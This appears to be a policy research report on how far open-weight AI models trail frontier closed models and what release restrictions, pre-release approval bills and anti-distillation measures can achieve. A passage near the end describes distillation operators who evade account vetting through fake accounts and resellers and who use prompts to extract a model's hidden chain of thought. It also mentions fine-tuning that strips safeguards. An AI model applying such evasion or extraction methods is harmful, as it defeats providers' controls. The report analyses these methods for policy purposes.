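However, simply multiplying the gains is likely to overstate the follower's advantage. A company that trains on a leader's answers has less need to work out the leader's post-training recipe, so the gains from copying and distillation partly overlap. The improvements to small transformers overlapped in the same way.

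The result also depends on which abilities the follower wants to match. For a narrow ability, such as competition mathematics, distillation can reduce the compute needed by far more than tenfold, and a company with little compute may match the leader. For the whole range of a frontier model's abilities, the savings are smaller and the starting gap may be larger than tenfold. MiniMax's budget for research and training was about 22 times smaller than Anthropic's in 2025, so a sixfold efficiency gain would still have left it almost fourfold behind.

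## How far behind are followers, and does cheaper training close the gap?

Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax on research and training compute in 2025, yet most measurements put the best open-weight models about three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models are a convenient sample of followers because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. The sample leaves out followers that keep their weights private, so it is only a rough guide to how fast followers in general catch up.

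### Epoch AI's general index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model m has a single capability, C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

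$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score 73%. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The original GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126, and GPT-5 has 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as a match for GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. The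 lag varied a great deal, and for a while in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged the leading model by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average rose to six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Under that stricter rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, had not caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The first rule may count the two as equal because both scores are uncertain by several points.

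The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the earlier estimate was so uncertain and Epoch AI had changed its method.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end programming, while American policymakers were taking comfort in estimates that America led by six to 12 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimates that the gap is now perhaps three to five months.

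Moonshot's own results, on 35 benchmarks, were more mixed. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long texts or advanced mathematics in any depth.

The estimated lag for this one model depends heavily on the index:

| Measurement | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
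| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | 95 days |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |

The 95 days come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the other figures come from scaling01. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at both. The ECI accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 therefore looks like a sudden leap on the Intelligence Index but steady progress on the ECI. The ECI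 seems the safer guide because it draws on a wider range of tests.

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score and the open model's weights becoming public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 and was only 64 days behind. The lag then grows each day until a better open model comes out, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. On the same day, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

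In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in the Intelligence Index that June and projected that the gap would close completely, coincidentally also on 3 December. He warned against believing this result. When he repeated the extrapolation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was nearly flat, at just under five months.

The Intelligence Index has since changed its mix of tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the revised version scores Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The article forecasts that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Raschka's figure from about the same time is still three months.

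### Longer lags on cybersecurity and private tests

Open-weight models are further behind in some areas than they are on general indexes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July. The previous Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on narrow tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI's internal tests of earlier open models had found a gap of six to 10 months. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

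The long attacks may be the better guide to real use, since they require a model to pursue a goal through many steps. The result was similar on a very different test, Epoch AI's benchmark of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, where open models trailed by about seven months.

Estimates of the lag differ most between public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones. A comparison across nine public and eight private benchmarks, from before K3's release, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public tests and eight to 10 months on the private ones. It divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each step. For instance, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several steps 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap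 was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew on both kinds of test.

The two figures probably differ because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, or let some of the questions slip into the training data. If so, the private figure is closer to the truth, and the lag in everyday work could be longer still. But the private figure could overstate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to some of the FrontierMath questions, which could make its models look better than they are. The true gap may well be somewhere between the two figures.

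*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history, because a test that once separated the best models from the rest eventually becomes easy for all of them. K3 and Fable 5 scored within a point of each other on GPQA-Diamond but about ten points apart on Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who looked only at GPQA-Diamond, the older test, would conclude that the gap had closed.

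### Unreleased models and forecasts

These lags, like those for GPT-3 and o1, start from a model's release, not from the end of its training. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, but scaling01 says Anthropic's staff had used a version since 24 February. American companies also tend to do more safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the true gap.

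However, a secret model doesn't always change the measured lag. K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos would not change the date when the frontier passed K3's level, though it would change the estimate of how long followers need to reach the current frontier.

The usual figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Policymakers often want a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two periods are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was about five months behind on the first measure, but Chinese developers would need eight and a half to 11 months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview. The forecast is longer because the fitted trend for American models is steeper.

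Later results suggest this forecast was somewhat pessimistic. In November, seven months after Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. scaling01 had put Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos on the ECI. But K3 looked stronger on Artificial Analysis' tests than on the ECI, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

### How capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

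Cheaper training helps followers reach a capability the leader already has, but it also lets the leader train something better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

$$p=f(i)=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

A developer invests i dollars in training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts operations into performance and depends on training methods. Both improve over time, so the curve f, which relates dollars to performance, shifts.

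Cheaper training has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. For example, according to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same amount of money buys a better model.

Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, and three developers keep their budgets constant. The leader spends $64 million and reaches a new capability today. A company with $4 million can match today's leader in two years, and a university group with $250,000 can do so in four. By then, the leader's $64 million will buy a model that would cost about $16 billion to train with today's chips and methods. All three developers will have the original capability, but the leader will still have the same advantage in compute.

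Pilz and colleagues relax several assumptions behind this picture. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders may also keep better methods to themselves, in which case followers get less performance for the same spending. But a developer that releases its weights narrows the gap, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

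The shared architecture affects performance through f_a. When a leader publishes a better design, every developer's curve rises at once, which helps followers reach old capabilities sooner but leaves the developers' order unchanged. If the design also helps more at larger scale, as the transformer seems to, publishing it can widen the performance gap.

### Ceilings and dangerous capabilities

Followers can catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for recognizing handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer could gain almost nothing by spending more. Near the ceiling, cheaper training no longer gives the leader a meaningful improvement (the performance effect), but it still helps other developers reach the same level (the access effect). Some applications also have a practical ceiling. For example, a better language model barely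 improves a filter that already catches nearly all harmful phrases.

Few of the abilities in dispute today appear to be near such a ceiling. Even if one is, the leader may keep its customers because its model is built into products they already use. In other fields, a small advantage is worth a lot. In share trading, for example, a slightly faster or more accurate system can take most of the profit.

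Dangerous capabilities should normally appear first in the leaders' models, though Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may overlook one without rigorous testing. As training gets cheaper, other developers reach the same capabilities, whether or not the leader has moved further ahead. A lead therefore helps in a race for the best product but doesn't stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The leader's stronger model may still help people defend against weaker ones.

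*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the five-month interval agrees reasonably well with the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured. The interval is about seven months if counted from the first internal use of Mythos in February.

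Pilz and colleagues' model works less well when a dangerous capability needs little compute. They point out that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Many organizations could train a specialized biological model with that much compute, so the largest spenders would not necessarily reach the capability first.

### Turning a compute gap into a lag

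The access effect gives a rough way to calculate how long a follower needs. Suppose that the follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, and that its compute, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor g each year. This growth includes both efficiency gains and the follower's own rising budget. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when

$$\frac{g^{\,t}}{k}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

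If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and sixfold annual growth, its lag t is 2.30/1.79 years, or about 15 months. With a third of the compute and 24-fold annual growth, the lag is about four months. A developer would get 24-fold growth if its methods became six times as efficient each year and its computing budget grew fourfold.

| Compute gap, k | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 24 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
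| 3 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 22 | 34 months | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months |

The equation can also give the effective gap, k, from a known lag. Four months is a third of a year, so a four-month lag implies that k is the cube root of g. That is 1.8 if g is 6, 2.9 if g is 24, and 3.9 if g is 60. The effective gap would therefore be roughly two- to fourfold, far below the 11- or 22-fold difference in spending on research and training.

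Three things could explain the discrepancy. Followers may make up for much of the gap by copying methods and by distillation. The guesses in the previous section came to roughly a sixfold advantage from these, which would reduce a tenfold gap to 1.7-fold, or a lag of three and a half months at g = 6. Leaders also spend a large part of their research compute on experiments and unreleased models, so the gap between final training runs may be smaller than the gap between budgets. Finally, the true lag may be longer than four months. If it is nine months, the effective gap is about 3.8-fold at g = 6 and nearly 11-fold at g = 24.

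If the estimate of a four-month lag holds, the follower will reach the leader's present level in four months, but the leader will have moved ahead by then. If both grow at the same rate, k and the lag stay constant. The follower catches up only if it grows faster, if the leader stops, or if both reach a ceiling.

The same equation can convert the advantage of a secret method into time. If a leader's unpublished methods make its compute m times as effective, the follower's lag grows by ln m / ln g years. At g = 6, a fivefold advantage adds about 11 months. The better expert ratio that Moonshot found for Kimi K2 would add about one month if kept secret, since V3's ratio required 15% more compute. Lacking the transformer entirely would add a little over three years, based on the 352-fold gain over the LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. That estimate is very uncertain, and a developer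 without transformers would also miss many later improvements that depend on them. Still, these examples suggest that the added lag depends heavily on which part of an architecture a leader keeps secret.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

The whole calculation depends on g, and published estimates of yearly gains range from about threefold to 60-fold. Most measure only efficiency, so growth in a follower's own budget adds to these gains.

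The lowest figures come from long historical records. ImageNet training costs fell 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also cite findings that chips doubled in computing power per dollar about every two years and that better methods halved the compute for image classification every nine months. Together these give 3.6-fold a year, close to the fall in cost. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that better methods alone halved the compute needed every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Whitfill objects that better methods tended to appear in larger models, and adjusting for this would lower the figure to roughly twofold.

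A later estimate by Epoch AI's Ho and others, from December 2025, is about sixfold a year. The highest estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold, come from measuring how quickly the least compute needed to reach an existing score has fallen. These results depend heavily on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues measured the fall in compute needed for a fixed score over roughly two and a half years, which works out to about fivefold a year among the major developers and 36-fold a year with small developers included.

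Critics of the high figures can point to distillation, which makes small models look extremely efficient if the teacher's compute isn't counted. Training aimed at benchmarks has a similar effect because it raises scores more than ability. Selecting the model that reached each score with the least compute also favors lucky results and heavily tuned models. Some improvements work only at large scale, so a rate measured on small models may not apply to a frontier run.

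The high figures are still useful despite these objections. A follower wants to reach a known level by any available means, including distillation, so a rate that includes distillation may be more relevant for estimating a lag than one that measures only better algorithms. But using such a rate and also reducing k to allow for distillation would count the same help twice.

The measured lags can't show which value is right. A tenfold gap with 60-fold annual growth gives a lag of about seven months, and so does a threefold gap with sixfold annual growth. In the first case, a follower's large disadvantage in compute hardly matters because the compute needed to match old capabilities falls so quickly. In the second, followers must already have made up for most of the disadvantage by some other means, and would fall further behind without it.

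### Training a model and using one

The cost of using AI has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model on the benchmark, so it doesn't belong in the lag equation.

The cost of training a model and the cost of using it can move in opposite directions. When developers train a small model on extra text, they pay more for training, but users get a cheaper model. Better software for running models and competition between hosting companies can also lower the price of an answer without making a rival easier to train.

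Cheaper training lets more organizations build a model with a given capability, and cheaper use lets more people run one. If the weights are public, the second group can grow without the first. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That price covers running the model but not training it, which Z.ai had already paid for.

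## What can limits on access to a model achieve?

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it could no longer choose who used the model to write attacks on Firefox. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, so it can still choose its users and cut any of them off. The usefulness of that control depends on how soon someone else offers an equivalent model to the people Anthropic turns away.

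### Ways to limit access

A developer that withholds its weights usually still offers the model as a service. Users send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can filter the answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues call this structured access in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and admits more over time. The developer can also check who its customers are before serving them. Governments can require approval before a release, and governments and companies can try to stop rivals from training on a model's answers.

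| Measure | What it controls | What a follower can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | Copying the model and modifying it in private | Train its own model |
| Monitored service | What users ask for and receive | Collect the answers and train on them |
| Release to selected users first | Who benefits in the first months | Pursue a goal it now knows is reachable |
| Vetting customers | Who can open an account | Buy access through a middleman |
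| Approval before release | Whether and when developers under that law can release a model | Release a model from another country |
| Restricting distillation | Training on the leader's answers | Distil an open-weight model, or rely on its own reinforcement learning |

All of these measures control a particular model and leave the shared base untouched.

Some of the controls can also be bypassed. When Meta released its first LLaMA model in 2023, it restricted access to the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. People can pass copies to each other directly, and the developer can't recall them. A monitored service has weaknesses too. For example, customers who are allowed to fine-tune the model may be able to train away its safeguards.

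### How long does withholding a model work?

The usual argument against withholding a model is that it buys time but doesn't prevent anything. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Other developers can build an equivalent model within some period.
2. At least one of them will give access to the people the leader excluded, for instance by publishing its weights.
3. Those people have the hardware and skill to use what they get.

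If all three hold, the leader's restriction delays misuse until a follower has both built and released its own model. Discussions of replication mostly concern the premise about building, which the shared base helps to make true. The premise about release gets less attention, although it can matter just as much. If n developers can build an equivalent, and each independently has a probability p of publishing its weights, then

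$$P(\text{at least one release})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each developer has a 20% chance of releasing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two developers and 89% with ten. Anything that makes replication easier can add developers, and so weaken a restriction, even if most followers are as cautious as the leader. These figures assume that developers decide independently, which they don't. A law or a frightening incident could lead every developer in a country to withhold its weights at once, and the number of developers would then matter much less.

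Developers can replicate a model long before anyone releases a comparable one publicly, as happened with GPT-3. The early developers of similar models, including DeepMind, kept their weights private, which extended the wait for a public release to about two years.

| Restricted model | The developer's limit | Open-weight model that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Restricted interface | OPT-175B (weaker, and only on application) or GLM-130B | 23 or 27 months |
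| DALL-E 2 | Selected users at first | Stable Diffusion, though nobody has shown it was as good | 4 months |
| o1 | Weights and most of the method withheld | DeepSeek-R1, for mathematics and programming contests | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Limited website, no commercial use | Protenix-v1 | 21 months |
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | GLM-5.3, for some cyberattack skills | about 5 months |

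The delays range from four months to more than two years, and the restrictions excluded different groups. OpenAI's customers could use o1 from the start, so withholding the weights mainly affected those who wanted to modify the model or escape monitoring. AlphaFold 3's terms shut out drug companies, which had the money and the motive to support an alternative. The restriction on Mythos shut out almost everyone, including many software makers who might have used it to find flaws in their own products.

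Delaying attackers' access to a model helps only if defenders use the time. Suppose software makers need eight months to fix the flaws a new model can find. If they get the model five months before attackers do, they are exposed for three months instead of eight. A software maker without early access may gain a little from its suppliers' fixes, but it still has to fix all the flaws in its own software after the capability has spread.

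### Most misusers can only download

People who run scams, harass someone or break into computers for money rarely have the funds or staff to train a frontier model. But a government with a strong AI industry can have an equivalent built, so restricting access to a leader's model delays it only by the time its industry takes to catch up.

The lag affects ordinary misusers only indirectly, because they get access when a developer publishes its weights. If every capable developer kept its weights private, a restriction could last for years. Withholding weights can therefore still work against criminals even if a rival company quickly replicates the model.

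Not everyone who can download a model can run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, which also takes hardware, usable software and documentation. They estimate that running DeepSeek-V3 privately takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $256,000 excluding servers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Storing each weight in four bits, with 20% extra memory for running the model, would take 1.7 terabytes, or 12 H200 chips costing about $384,000.

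Most individuals can't afford the hardware to run the largest models, but they can rent it by the hour or pay a hosting company per token. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens of output from V3, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4. A hosting company can see which models its customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor misuse. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine this way. A small model distilled from R1 runs on a personal computer, and many image generators run on a phone. The cost of hardware therefore protects against private misuse of only the largest models, and only until smaller ones become as capable.

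### The debate over open weights

Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for restricting some releases. They agreed that openness had greatly benefited software and, up to 2023, AI. They worried about future models that could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Once such a model's weights are public, users can disable its safeguards or fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities, and the developer cannot undo the release.

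Seger and colleagues also explained why open-source software might be a misleading guide to open models. When a programmer finds a flaw in ordinary software, the fix is often simple and most users want to install it. Researching a flaw in a large model takes much longer, and the fix may not be straightforward. Someone who exploits the flaw also has a reason to keep the old version. They therefore expected openness to favour attackers more as models improved. They recommended withholding some highly capable models "at least initially", with special access for researchers and auditors, and thought better defences might later make those models safe to publish.

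Kapoor and colleagues objected that most warnings about open models had not compared them with anything, though they did not dispute that a release is irreversible. They argued that assessments should measure marginal risk, which is the additional risk from an open model compared with closed models or existing technology. If a model describes a dangerous pathogen but Wikipedia contains the same facts, the answer alone adds little risk. A full assessment in their framework takes six steps, which identify the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of building new defences, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They applied this standard to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, but stressed that an incomplete study could still be right.

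Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. Closed models offered limited protection, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner.

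Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques, but open generators let people with no special skill make pictures of a particular person, and had already caused documented harm. The researchers thought it was too late to contain the generators, which were public and ran on ordinary devices. They favoured action against models built specially to make such images and against the distribution of the images.

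The finding on software flaws has not held up well. It rested on the lack of known cases in early 2024, when open models were far weaker. Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox has since shown that an open model can produce working attacks cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and they warned that the balance could change as models improved. A temporary restriction like the one on Mythos is one way to preserve defenders' advantage. Their framework can therefore support temporarily restricting a particular model, even though people often cite it in defence of open weights.

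Marginal risk also depends on what other developers have already published. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, another open model with the same cyber skills adds little risk. The first open release at a given capability level adds most of the risk. A developer who expects a competitor to publish next month can argue that publishing today makes the danger arrive only a month sooner. Each developer may be right about its own release, but together they could make dangerous models available much earlier than any of them would have chosen.

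Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework leaves out unforeseen risks and doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. Those benefits include transparency, research that closed services prevent, and the ability to use a model on private data that people may not want to send to an AI company.

### What US policy has said

In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition among the developers of the most advanced models, because compute and other resources would still be scarce. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on chips in 2024 alone, while the proposed national research computing program would have received $2.6 billion over six years.

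NTIA expected larger benefits for those who build on models. A start-up can adapt an open model without paying to train one, and a hospital or school can keep sensitive data on its own machines. NTIA also warned that many open models could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and talent. By this account, a ban on open weights would do little to protect the leaders' technical position and would mostly hurt small companies and researchers.

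The prediction about the frontier has been more accurate for technology than for sales. In July 2026, the top five models by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models could do many routine tasks at as little as a fiftieth of the cost. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but the figures suggest that followers can take customers from the leaders without matching their best models.

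Mythos changed the debate in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented and describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Those capabilities are an obvious reason to limit a model's release, but companies can also have commercial reasons to do so. Seger and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies were restricting their models because of both misuse and competition.

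Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, which implied that a restriction could provide about that much time. Axios notes that Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later. K3 came close to the leading models mostly on general benchmarks, so it doesn't refute the estimate for cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 is better evidence, and its lag of about five months is just below Amodei's range.

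The Trump administration first relied on an executive order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which results would lead a developer to hold back a model.

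In October the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord in which they promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The force, a group of senior officials, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

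Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, said that companies must vet their products before release but argued against a general slowdown because adversaries would "continue to advance the technology" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This applies the argument about buying time to whole countries. It is stronger against a long halt in development than against a few weeks of testing, which would use up only part of a lead of several months.

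### Approval before release

On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If that is right, companies already treat the voluntary process much like a requirement, and the bill would mainly add a legal basis for refusing a release.

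Two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic's staff had reportedly used for more than a month before the company announced it. But most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, and if open-weight models keep following at their current lag, they could pass today's frontier well before then.

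Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further. Her framework would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

The leading developers' own position is less clear. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would arguably have made it harder to block a dangerous release than it is today. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed independent safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

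An approval rule can stop a leading American developer from releasing a model that fails the required tests, and it can stop American developers behind it from publishing a dangerous equivalent. But it can't stop a company in China from putting weights on the internet. This greatly limits the rule's effect on people who misuse models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the US government had blocked every American open-weight release this year, the most capable model a criminal could download would have been the same.

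Approval would do more if other countries had similar rules, or if only American companies could reach a particular capability. It is also useful against dangers that don't depend on copying, such as the harm that faults in a closed model can cause when many millions of people use it. Testing before release may catch some of those faults.

### Measures against distillation

Restricting distillation is meant to slow the followers. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They listed the models each company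 had allegedly used, and alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data it got through malicious distillation. That cost may be small. The 1.5 billion tokens that DeepSeek might have collected from Claude would have cost about $22,500 at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agencies allege that DeepSeek also used other companies' models, but they say its organized campaigns began in late 2024. DeepSeek released V3 that December, so those campaigns had little time to affect it. They could have contributed much more to later models.

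The alleged methods show why vetting customers is difficult. The agencies describe false accounts, requests sent through cloud providers and resellers that remove identifying details, and a grey market of "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched to another automatically. Some prompts tried to recover a model's hidden chain of thought by asking it to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Just Security reports that Anthropic had earlier counted more than 16 million exchanges from over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a simple usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would also block many honest customers.

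The agencies advised American companies to get better at spotting unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and to share what they learn with each other, according to MeriTalk. They also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. This could make the stolen training data worse than useless, but The Next Web points out that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers with no warning. If 10,000 of a company's 10 million accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that flagged 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,000 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent customers' accounts.

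Better detection of distillation could slow a follower by a few months. If distillation makes a follower's compute about four times as effective, as guessed earlier, and better detection cut that to two times, the lag would grow by ln 2 / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. The added lag is about four and a half months if g is 6, and two and a half months if g is 24. The true effect could well be smaller, because a blocked company can distil an open-weight model or generate more training data with its own model. Releasing a model only to selected users means giving up most sales, but it is probably the most effective protection, since most of the routes the agencies describe depend on a service that almost anyone can join.

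Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of foreign companies that depend on distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This may be true of their future progress, but the models they have already trained keep working after the teacher model becomes unavailable.

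The US government has also threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Penalties don't depend on detecting each account, but they require convincing evidence of who was responsible. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing them.

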